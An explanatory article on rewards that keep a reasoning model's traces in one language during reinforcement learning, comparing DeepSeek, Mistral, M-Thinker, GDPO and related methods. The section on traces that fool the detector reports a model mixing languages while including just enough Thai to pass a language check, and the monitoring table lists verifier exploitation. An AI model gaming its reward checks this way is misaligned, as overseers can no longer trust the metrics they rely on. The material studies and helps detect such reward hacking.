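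Some tasks also require more than one language. DeepSeek applied its reward to general requests as well as reasoning questions, and a model can hardly reason about translating a Chinese poem without quoting it. A developer could exempt such requests, or ignore quoted text when computing the reward, although a model might then learn to put its reasoning in quotation marks.

### DeepSeek's comparison with and without the reward

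DeepSeek tested its reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model it had trained on R1's data. It ran reinforcement learning with and without the reward for about 5,000 steps. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward but remained stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

DeepSeek presents the results as curves and gives no figures for the differences. The axis for consistency runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so even without the reward, at least about six in seven words stayed in the target language. The mixing was fairly mild, though one foreign word in seven would still be hard on a reader who didn't know the language. The axis for AIME runs from 45% to 62.5%. The one for LiveCodeBench runs from 38% to 50%, so the coding loss was at most 12 points, and DeepSeek's description suggests that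 it was much smaller.

This is good evidence that the reward can stop a decline in consistency, because DeepSeek compared two runs of the same model. It is weaker evidence about the reward's effect on performance. With a single curve for each condition, a slight difference in coding could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 is also more than 90 times larger than the model tested, and its performance might drop more or less. DeepSeek also measured consistency with the reward itself, so the curve would have looked just as good if the model had found a way to raise the score without writing more readable text. DeepSeek says that the reward makes the output more readable, but it did not ask readers to compare traces from the two runs.

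### Following the language of the question

If every training question is in English, a reward for matching the question's language teaches the model only to write English. Mistral therefore translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. It also told the model in the prompt to write its thoughts and summary in the user's language.

*Magistral* reports that these changes were enough for the model to follow the user's language closely, with very little switching. The model could also reason in languages outside the six. Mistral says performance on reasoning tasks did not decline, but it doesn't support this with a pair of runs like DeepSeek's.

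Wang and colleagues tested a bonus modeled on Mistral's. They used the accuracy-only training described above but added 0.1 to the reward for responses in the target language. On MMATH, the average share of steps in the question's language was 93% with the bonus and 1% without it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the shares were 98% and 7%. So a small bonus can be enough, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues expected. When all the rollouts are correct, even 0.1 determines which ones training favors. But the bonus lowered accuracy in these experiments, so Mistral's claim about performance may not hold for every model and language.

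### Traces that fool the detector

Another reward in M-Thinker encourages the model to reason as well in other languages as it does in English. DeepSeek-V3 compares the model's trace with a correct English trace for the same problem and gives a score from 0 to 1 based on how much their intermediate results overlap. A correct answer in the right language then earns 1 plus this score.

When Wang and colleagues reproduced this method on their own models, the combination went wrong. In one test, the model correctly answered a probability question written in Thai. Its trace began in Thai but soon mixed in Chinese and English, often within a single sentence, and a few words of Korean. Yet langdetect classified the trace as Thai with a probability of 0.9999995.

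That number is the detector's confidence that Thai is the right label for the text, and it doesn't mean that nearly all of the text is Thai. Because Thai has its own script, even a moderate amount of Thai in a mixed passage is probably strong evidence for the label. M-Thinker's penalty requires the detector to find only one language, which it did in this case.

Wang and colleagues think the model drew on its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to score well with the judge and included enough Thai to pass the language check. Their results are consistent with this. The 0.1 bonus, which used the same kind of detector on the whole response but no judge, was largely effective. The 4-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 86% of its steps in the target language with M-Thinker's much harsher penalty, compared with 93% with the bonus.

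The original M-Thinker paper reported nearly 100% consistency, but it measured this with the same rule used in training. A trace that wrongly earned the reward would also have passed the evaluation. This doesn't show that the paper's models exploited the rule, since they were trained from different starting models on different data.

A stricter evaluation also lowered M-Thinker's score more than those of the other methods. Wang and colleagues measured the percentage of responses that were both correct and mostly in the target language. When they raised the required share of steps in that language from 80% to 95%, the score fell from 38.2% to 22.9% for M-Thinker, but only from 31.6% to 27.2% for the simple bonus.

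A script check would probably have caught the Thai trace. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses one to prevent a similar problem. Its main reward uses a multilingual model to measure how close the output is in meaning to a reference text. Mixed-language text could score well on that, so the researchers add 1 point if all the characters belong to the right script. They call this bonus a hard constraint, but similarity can outweigh it. Similarity is worth up to 1.5 points, so a mixed output with perfect similarity still scores higher than a consistent output with a similarity below one third.

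### Checking the trace line by line

Wang and colleagues propose scoring a response by the share of its lines that are in the target language. A program removes the mathematics, skips lines that contained only formulas, and runs langdetect on each remaining line. Chinese lines in a Thai trace therefore lower the score, even if the rest of the trace is in Thai.

They also raise the requirement gradually, in a method they call Progressive Code-Switching:

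1. Translate 30% of the lines in a set of English traces into the target language, and use the mixed traces in the supervised start.
2. During reinforcement learning, give 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 if at least 10% of the lines are in the target language. Wrong answers earn 0.1. Outputs with broken formatting or heavy repetition earn nothing.
3. Every 40 steps, check how many of the correct, well-formed responses meet the requirement. If at least 90% do, raise it by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%.

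The requirement rises from 10% to 95% in nine increases, which take at least 360 of the 600 training steps. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 97% of its reasoning steps on MMATH in the target language. The researchers also tried a version without the rising requirement, in which a correct answer earned a bonus of 0.1 times the share of lines in the target language. This bonus resembles DeepSeek's reward on a smaller scale. Language consistency rose faster in this version, but accuracy was lower throughout training. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the model switching languages before it could reason well in the new one.

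Checking by line leaves a loophole, because a model could put its English reasoning in one long line and keep the other lines in Thai. The longest lines did grow in most languages. In French they averaged 223 tokens, compared with 184 under the simple bonus. However, langdetect assigned at least 96.7% of the longest lines to the target language, and DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers used as a second check, found mixing in at most 1.6% of them. The second check is more convincing because the model had not trained against it.

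It is still unclear whether this reward would have stopped M-Thinker's reward hacking. Progressive Code-Switching has no judge comparing traces with English ones, so its model had less to gain from mixing languages. A direct test would be to add M-Thinker's judge to the line-by-line reward and check whether the mixing returns.

### When the reward has no effect

A language reward can only reinforce a language that the model sometimes uses. If all the rollouts in a group are in English, they get the same language score, so the score doesn't affect their advantages.

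Jinnai encountered this problem when training Qwen-3-8B to reason in Japanese. After brief supervised training, the model received partial rewards for correct format, a Japanese trace and a correct answer. Only 6 of 192 sampled traces contained any Japanese after 4,000 steps, and the number was the same after 15,000. With a version of the model that had extensive further pretraining on Japanese text, the share reached 100% within a few hundred steps, even on questions written in English.

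Jinnai's conclusion that Japanese pretraining and the language reward are both necessary seems too strong, since Wang and colleagues got Qwen3-8B-Base to write over 99% of its steps in Japanese without any extra pretraining. Their model had already reached 99% after its initial supervised training, which included 10,000 examples in Japanese, while Jinnai deliberately stopped the supervised stage early. The model probably has to produce the language often enough before reinforcement learning begins, whether it learns to do so from pretraining or from examples.

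About 85% of the traces from Jinnai's model opened with a question about whether the model was allowed to solve this type of problem. The question is in good Japanese, so a language reward would not discourage it, but it contains no information about the solution.

### Language rewards in 2026

Developers were still using such rewards in 2026, in several forms. In training MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI counted the non-English words in the trace, $n$, and used

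$$R_{\text{lang}} = \max(1 - 0.005\,n,\ 0)$$

with a weight of 0.5. Each foreign word therefore costs 0.0025, regardless of the length of the trace, and after 200 words there is nothing left to lose. In a trace of 20,000 words, 200 foreign words would take DeepSeek's reward down only to 0.99. Counting words also prevents a trick that DeepSeek's formula allows, in which a model dilutes its foreign words with English filler. The target is always English, because English dominates the training data, so this reward would penalize a French trace even if the question were in French.

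Microsoft AI found that a change in sampling worked about as well against isolated foreign words. With top-p sampling, the model chooses each token only from the most likely candidates, here those that make up 97% of the probability, so a Chinese word with a tiny probability never appears. This would not stop a model that had come to prefer Chinese from using it, because Chinese words would be among the likely candidates.

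Two projects use language detectors on both the trace and the answer. *R3S* (2026) gives no reward unless the language is consistent, so a correct answer with a trace in the wrong language gets 0, while a wrong answer in the right language gets 0.1. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, uses a milder reward that gives the trace somewhat more weight than the answer.

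| Source | Text checked | Measure | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI | trace | number of non-English words | bonus of up to 0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | each line of the response | langdetect | bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that meet the requirement |
| *R3S* | trace and answer | langdetect | no reward if either is in the wrong language |
| *ReasonXL* | trace (60%) and answer (40%) | fastText | weight of 0.2 |
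| *Jais 3* | answer only | share of letters in the wrong script | deduction |

Jais 3 is the exception, because its verifiers check only the text after the closing tag. The model can reason in English or a mixture of languages without losing reward, as long as it answers in Arabic.

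## Combining the rewards

GRPO needs a single number for each rollout, so a developer who wants correct answers, proper tags and a consistent language has to combine several rewards into one, usually as a weighted sum.

### What the weights mean

The weights determine how much extra accuracy would make language mixing worthwhile. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a correct answer earns 1 and the language reward is the share of words in the target language. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ when it keeps to one language, and with probability $p + \Delta$ when it writes 20% of the words in another. The format reward is the same in both cases and cancels out. Mixing then gives the higher expected reward if

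$$(p + \Delta) + 0.8 > p + 1, \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta > 0.2.$$

It has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

In *Magistral*, a well-formatted output earns 0.1, a correct answer another 0.9, and consistent language another 0.1. Losing the language bonus is worthwhile if

$$0.1 + 0.9(p + \Delta) > 0.1 + 0.9p + 0.1, \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta > \tfrac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.11.$$

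Here the threshold is about 11 points.

The two designs differ most at the extremes. DeepSeek's threshold grows with the amount of mixing, so a trace entirely in the wrong language could never be worthwhile. Mistral's threshold is 11 points for a complete switch and zero for a few foreign words that don't change the classifier's result. In the earlier example, the model solved a Thai question three times out of four in English and once in four in Thai. That 50-point gain would be enough to favor English under Mistral's weights, but DeepSeek's would still favor Thai.

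These thresholds concern expected reward before normalization. GRPO's normalization within each group can greatly change how much each reward matters.

### How GRPO changes the weights

Four rollouts scored with DeepSeek-R1's summed reward might all have the right tags. Two are entirely in the target language, and two are only 60% in it.

| Rollout | Accuracy | Format | Language | Total | Advantage |
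|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one language | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +1.30 |
| Correct, 60% in language | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | +0.56 |
| Wrong, one language | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.56 |
| Wrong, 60% in language | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −1.30 |

The mean total is 2.3 and the standard deviation is 0.54. With only an accuracy reward, both correct rollouts would get +1. With the combined reward, the mixed-language rollout gets less than half the advantage of the single-language one. Its advantage is still positive, so the update reinforces it, although across the whole group the update favors a single language.

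Suppose all four rollouts are correct and their language shares are 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.99. The standard deviation is only 0.007, and dividing by it gives advantages of −1.41, 0, +1.41 and 0. The third rollout gets a larger advantage than the correct, clean one in the table, even though the four rollouts barely differ. In a 500-word trace, the gap between 0.98 and 1.00 is ten words, which might all be names or variables that the program counted as foreign.

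If only one reward varies within a group, its weight has no effect on the advantages. Making the language reward count for a thousandth as much, for example, would shrink the reward differences and the standard deviation by the same factor. Such groups should become more common as the model learns to solve most of its training questions.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation sets a minimum level of noise in the update, and that this minimum rises as the variance of the rewards falls. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division made outputs both better and more varied when training against a learned reward model with noisy, closely spaced scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. DeepSeek's language share is more like the learned model's scores, since it takes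 many values and its small differences may be counting errors.

### Normalizing over a minibatch

In *Magistral*, Mistral subtracts the group's mean from each reward, but then divides the results by their standard deviation across a whole minibatch, which contains many groups.

Suppose a minibatch contains only the two groups above, with DeepSeek's rewards. Rewards in the first group differ from their mean by ±0.7 and ±0.3, and those in the second by at most 0.01. The standard deviation over all eight is 0.38, so the correct, clean rollout in the first group gets +1.84, and the best rollout in the second gets +0.03 instead of +1.41. The small difference now has a small effect, and the reward weights work more as intended.

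This works only if the minibatch also contains larger differences in reward. If the model solved nearly every question, language would again be almost the only thing that changed the reward, and the division would magnify its effect. Mistral's practice of replacing mastered problems with harder ones probably helps prevent this.

### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, address another problem with adding rewards, which is that different combinations can receive the same advantage. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

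$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{i,k} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{1,k}, \dots, r_{G,k})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{1,k}, \dots, r_{G,k})}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is reward $k$ for rollout $i$, and $w_k$ is its weight. A final step normalizes the sums over the batch so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

Their worked example has two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives exactly the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better rollout now meets both goals. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. (The figures are not ±1 and ±2 because the paper divides by one less than the number of rollouts when it computes the standard deviation.)

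With equal weights, GDPO gives zero advantages in another of the paper's examples, where Liu and colleagues write that it would give nonzero ones. Three rollouts earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no update. GDPO normalizes each reward before adding them, but the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

GDPO can give different advantages to rollouts with equal total rewards when one reward is rarer than the other. Suppose one rollout of four is correct but mixes languages, two are wrong but clean, and the last is wrong and mixed. If a rollout receives 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a clean trace, the first three each total 1. Using the population standard deviation, as in the other examples, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +0.58. GDPO, before batch normalization, gives +0.73 to the correct rollout and +0.42 to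 each of the clean ones.

### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Averaged over five runs, the model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. With a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division, format may have had too little influence. Magnifying a small reward can therefore help when the model hasn't yet learned the behavior it rewards.

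In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for an output of no more than 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 in percent, with the percentage of outputs over the limit in parentheses. The first two are small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
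| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, though none of the models regained its original accuracy. Across five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong outputs in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten and tied in one. Liu and colleagues' statement that it "consistently outperforms GRPO" is too strong for accuracy. On programming problems with a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO had fewer errors and overlong outputs.

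Other researchers have had mixed results with GDPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) found it about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average for questions about images. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, used it to train models to write image captions and also preferred it to GRPO. By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, lists GDPO among the ideas that failed.

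Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba Cloud report the worst result in *DVAO*, where they trained Qwen3-4B-Base for accuracy and length. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 25.8% before training, 39.0% after GRPO on the summed rewards, and 13.4% after GDPO. Normalizing the rewards separately probably didn't cause the drop, because a version that did this without the final batch step reached 38.8%. Liu and colleagues, however, had found that training sometimes failed without the batch step. Jiang and colleagues were testing GDPO as a rival to their own method, and the collapse might reflect their settings.

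None of these experiments included a reward for keeping to one language.

### Whether GDPO magnifies near-constant rewards

GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, so it should magnify small differences in language even when accuracy also varies. The calculation in the table confirms this, using the language shares from the earlier example but with two of the answers wrong. Accuracy and language have equal weight, and the GDPO figures are from before the batch step.

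| Rollout | Language share | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.98 | +0.99 | −0.41 |
| Correct | 0.99 | +1.01 | +1.00 |
| Wrong | 1.00 | −0.99 | +0.41 |
| Wrong | 0.99 | −1.01 | −1.00 |

GDPO would train the model away from a correct answer and toward a wrong one because of a difference of two percentage points in language. Its final batch step doesn't correct this, since it rescales all the advantages without changing their signs. Under GRPO, the same difference barely matters unless all the answers are equally good.

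The small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when every rollout has the same reward, as in Chen and colleagues' example of a format reward that is always 1. They write that it stabilizes a near-constant reward, but it is usually far too small to make much difference for the language shares here. With the value of 0.0001 used in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026), the advantage of 1.41 falls only to 1.39.

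Olaleye and colleagues point out that this is mainly a problem for continuous rewards. With four rollouts and a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation, computed their way, is either zero or at least 0.5. DeepSeek's language share is therefore much more prone to the problem than Mistral's all-or-nothing bonus. Normalization can still exaggerate a rare failure in larger groups. If one trace in a group of 16 loses such a bonus, its normalized language reward is −3.87, nearly four times the penalty for a wrong answer when half the answers are wrong.

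A small weight does help under GDPO, because GDPO applies the weight after normalization. With a language weight of 0.1, the first correct rollout in the table would get +0.86. A developer could also round the language score. Treating every share of 0.98 or more as 1, for instance, would remove the differences in the table.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automatically reduces a reward's weight as the reward approaches its maximum. The method multiplies the weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the average reward in the batch as a fraction of its possible range, and $\gamma$ controls how strong the reduction is. With $\gamma = 1$, a language reward averaging 0.99 keeps 1% of its weight and an accuracy reward averaging 0.5 keeps half. Both correct rollouts in the table would then get about +0.5 and both wrong ones about −0.5. If language consistency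 later fell to 0.9, the weight of the language reward would rise to 10%, which would partly counter the decline.

Jiang and colleagues instead weight each reward by its standard deviation. This fixes the problem for the group in the table, but not for the one where every answer is correct. In that group, only the language reward varies, so it gets all the weight.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained for accuracy and short outputs. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks over two or three runs.

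| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GRPO on the sum | 33.2 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 | 487 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 40.0 | 508 |
| Wang and colleagues | 49.9 | 856 |

Their method was the most accurate, and far ahead of GRPO at a similar length. Models trained with it also wrote much more than those trained with GDPO, so some of its lead over GDPO may come from weaker pressure to be brief. Jiang and colleagues' method had easily beaten GDPO in their own experiments. Each paper's own method came first in its own tests, so the ranking is less reliable than the arithmetic.

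### Sums, gates and conditional rewards

Adding the rewards together lets a model earn credit for consistent language even when its answer is wrong. A gate makes consistent language a condition for any reward. A conditional reward gives credit for language only if the answer is correct. The table shows what a rollout earns under a simple version of each. "Mixed" means that 80% of the words are in the target language.

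| Design | Correct, clean | Correct, mixed | Wrong, clean | Wrong, mixed | Mixing is worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | accuracy rises by over 20 points |
| Gate | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the detector misses it |
| Conditional | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | accuracy rises by over 11% of its current value |

The last threshold comes from comparing $1.8(p + \Delta)$ with $2p$, which gives $\Delta > p/9$. For mixing languages to earn a higher expected reward, it must raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on a question the model solves 90% of the time, but by only about 1.1 points on one it solves 10% of the time. A conditional language reward is therefore weakest on hard questions, where a readable trace may be most useful. If every rollout is wrong, the conditional reward has no effect, whereas a sum still favors the cleaner traces.

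A gate gives no reward to a correct trace that mixes languages, so a model that often mixes them gets little reward to learn from. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found a similar problem with strict format rules. A gate also increases the reward for fooling the language detector. A gate seems safer once the model keeps to one language most of the time.

The evidence for conditional rewards is strongest when the secondary goal is much easier than accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often outputs exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its original 55.4%, and overlong outputs rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and overlong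 outputs from 2.1% to 29.2%. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects. Part of the reason is that the original sum gave a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one, and the condition removed that tie.

A reward for keeping to one language may not behave like a reward for short output, because a model can shorten its output without solving the problem, but it can usually still write a full solution in one language. *Faithful GRPO* (2026), which tried to make traces about images consistent with their answers, is a closer comparison. Adding conditional rewards for consistency and visual grounding to the summed reward reduced inconsistent traces to 4.2% of the total but lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Using consistency alone, as a separately normalized constraint, reduced them to 0.54% and raised accuracy by 1.0 point. The two versions differ in more than the normalization,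 so the result doesn't rule out conditional rewards.

Making one reward depend on another also makes them correlated, so normalizing them separately partly counts accuracy twice. Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove this overlap mathematically, but the correction can reverse a reward's sign. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens when the correlation exceeds 0.55. In one mathematics experiment, accuracy and format were almost perfectly correlated, and training reduced the format reward from 0.67 to 0.13.

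A developer could also set a target and have the penalty's weight adjust automatically. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) specify how often a model may break a rule. The weight rises while violations exceed that rate and falls once they are below it. "Mix languages in at most 2% of traces" is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.1, and the developer would see when meeting the target reduces accuracy too much. Girgis and colleagues tested the method on a grid game, driving and mathematics, but not on language.

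The most sensible first attempt seems to be adding the rewards together, with a small, all-or-nothing language bonus, and using Mistral's minibatch normalization. The sum gives some credit for readable language on questions the model can't solve, and the normalization avoids dividing by a tiny standard deviation.

### Monitoring the rewards during training

A developer needs to plot each reward separately, because the total can rise while the most important one falls. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment on the smallest model, the length reward became almost perfect within about 100 steps while accuracy dropped. With GDPO, accuracy then recovered and kept improving, but with GRPO it started to fall again after about 400 steps. The average length reward under GRPO stayed nearly perfect even as the longest output in each batch grew sharply. Logging the extremes as well as the averages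 can reveal such cases.

The patterns below combine these results with failures from earlier sections.

| Curve | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | stays at zero | questions too hard, or a fault in extracting answers |
| Accuracy reward | rises while held-out accuracy falls | the model is exploiting the verifier |
| Format reward | jumps to nearly 1 while accuracy is flat | the model has learned only the tags |
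| Language reward | falls as accuracy rises | mixing helps more than the reward discourages it |
| Language reward | stays near 1 while a second detector finds mixing | the model is fooling the first detector |
| Length penalty | average near zero, longest output growing | a few runaway outputs |
| Trace length | falls toward zero | reasoning is disappearing or moving into the answer |

The second detector must not be part of the reward. Language scores should also be plotted separately for each language and for correct and wrong answers, because an average over mostly English questions could hide a complete switch to English on Thai questions.

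Each reward's standard deviation within groups and the size of the advantages it produces are both important. If the language shares in a typical group differ by 0.01 but the advantages are around 1.4, normalization is magnifying noise. The fraction of groups in which only the language reward varies shows how often this can happen under GRPO.

Some curves describe the model's overall behavior. *One Act, Many Masks* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, logs three that also apply here: token entropy, KL divergence and the clip fraction. A steep fall in token entropy means that the model's rollouts are becoming too similar to learn from. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, and the clip fraction is the share of update terms in which a probability has changed by more than the clipping limit allows. A sudden jump in either suggests that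 the updates are too large. When entropy collapses and then rises sharply, Verma recommends checking the spread of the rewards and the length of the outputs.

None of these curves can replace regular tests on questions outside the training set. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The test also has to be large enough. In another case, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when Verma expanded the test to 500.

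## Whether readable reasoning has to cost accuracy

A reward for readable text conflicts with an accuracy reward only if less readable traces reach more correct answers. If language mixing never helps, a developer can penalize it without losing accuracy. In DeepSeek's comparison, a language reward left mathematics scores about the same and coding scores slightly lower, which doesn't settle whether mixing helps. Other researchers have tried to measure the effect on accuracy more directly by changing the language of a trace and checking how the answers change.

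### Blocking switches between Chinese and English

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, on the MATH-500 problems in both English and Chinese. With the Chinese versions, 77.4% of its responses mixed the two languages, switching about seven times per problem on average. The English passages were mostly short and made up about 4% of the tokens. With the English versions, only 0.6% of responses contained any Chinese.

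To test whether the switches mattered, the researchers blocked them by removing English words, but not mathematical notation, from the tokens the model could choose. Accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500. A paired t-test, which compares the two conditions problem by problem, gave p = 0.0017, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same intervention had the opposite effect on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from China's university entrance examination, where the model did better when it could write only Chinese. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which questions in this style appear mostly in Chinese. The model was better at them in Chinese (87.7%) than in English translation (84.3%), but it still kept switching to English, which helps on other problems.

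They found four kinds of switch in the traces:

- The most common was a short phrase that is more exact or more compact in the other language. "Undefined" is a single token, for example, while the two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous.
- The model used English for technical terms, such as "Pythagorean identity".
- It used stock English phrases, such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer", in otherwise Chinese text.
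- When it was stuck, it sometimes changed language completely, and often still failed to solve the problem.

Only the first two could help with the mathematics in an obvious way. The stock phrases may simply come from the examples in earlier training.

The 5.6-point drop may overstate how much accuracy a model would lose if it were trained with a language reward. When a model is about to write an English word, blocking makes it continue with something it had assigned a lower probability, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could lower accuracy by itself. A model trained with a language reward has thousands of steps to learn how to finish the sentence in Chinese. Blocking doesn't always lower accuracy, though, since it improved results on the examination questions.

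### A probe that decides when to switch

If some switches help and others hurt, a program that could tell them apart would do better than either free mixing or a ban. Li and colleagues built one in four steps:

1. They took a point where the model had switched languages and generated the rest of the solution with the switch and without it. They also forced switches at points where the model was undecided between the languages.
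2. They labelled a switch beneficial if only the version with it reached the correct answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral if it made no difference.
3. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the label from the model's internal activations. It also received the direction of the switch, whether the model had made it unprompted, and how evenly the model was divided between the languages.
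4. While the model solved new problems, the probe blocked switches that it classified as harmful and forced ones that it classified as beneficial.

Of the 2,670 switches the researchers labelled on the exam questions, 76% were neutral, 14% beneficial and 10% harmful.

The probe raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 points on the examination questions across five random splits of the data. Each split held back a fifth of the problems for testing, so the gains amount to only between one and two problems out of 100 on MATH-500 and less than one out of about 24 on the examination. A probe trained on the examination questions also helped the model solve one more of the 30 AIME problems, but a probe trained on MATH-500 made no difference there.

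Li and colleagues also examined how mixing spreads during training, using saved checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Mixed-language responses rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. At most checkpoints they also scored higher than single-language responses (0.68 against 0.44 at step 800, for example), which would lead GRPO to reinforce them. Li and colleagues call this advantage consistent, but at step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher, 0.61 to 0.56. Only about one response in seven was in a single language by then, so the reversal could be noise. It could also mean that mixing kept increasing after it had stopped being useful.

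### Reasoning in a weaker language

Mistral tested Magistral Medium on AIME 2024 in seven languages, keeping the question, reasoning and answer in the same language each time. *Magistral* reports scores of 73.6% in English, 69.3% in Spanish, 68.5% in French, 66.8% in German, 66.7% in Italian, 65.0% in Russian and 63.7% in Chinese. The gaps from English equal about one to three questions out of 30. Mistral suggests that reasoning in the user's language may explain the gaps, but it also says they were about as large before reinforcement learning. If so, the language reward probably didn't cause most of the difference.

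The gaps were larger in models that had no such training. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 370 mathematics and science questions, each in 11 languages. The models often didn't write their traces in the language requested. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs used the requested language for only 46% of its AIME traces. It nearly always wrote in English when asked for French, and mostly in Chinese when asked for Japanese.

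The researchers then wrote the opening of each trace, a short statement in the requested language that the reasoning would be in that language. The model continued in the same language 98% of the time. The table shows how this affected accuracy, in percent, averaged over the 11 languages. MGSM consists of grade-school word problems and is by far the easiest of the three tests.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
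|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

Accuracy drops heavily on hard questions but only slightly on easy ones. Larger models also lose a smaller share of their original score. On AIME, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model lost about half its correct answers, and the 32-billion-parameter model lost a third.

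Qi and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 or 250 translated mathematics traces in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. With 100 examples, the model kept to Thai or Telugu almost all the time and to Japanese about 80% of the time, but it became less accurate on every test. Using 250 examples recovered very little of the lost accuracy. Evidently, so few examples can get a model to use a particular language but can hardly teach it to do competition mathematics in that language. Qi and colleagues suggested trying reinforcement learning next. Wang and colleagues later did so, and their small language bonus worked but reduced accuracy somewhat.

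Jinnai (July 2026) put much more training into a single language. After the model with extra Japanese pretraining had learned to write all its traces in Japanese, it went through a second stage of GRPO that rewarded only correct answers in the right format.

On most of the English benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, the finished model was competitive with the two models it came from, which reason mainly in English. Surprisingly, it fell behind them on science and mathematics questions written in Japanese. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training questions were in English, even though the traces were in Japanese. Jinnai concludes that reasoning in English is still better when judged on ability alone.

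Japanese traces didn't help with questions about Japanese culture either. The table gives scores in percent. Swallow is the model with extra Japanese pretraining, before Jinnai trained it.

| Test | Japanese traces | Swallow | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgments, from Japan | 86.7 | 88.3 | 70.8 |
| Everyday moral judgments, translated from English | 72.2 | 75.9 | 72.9 |
| Jubaku, on cultural bias | 85.8 | 97.9 | 92.9 |

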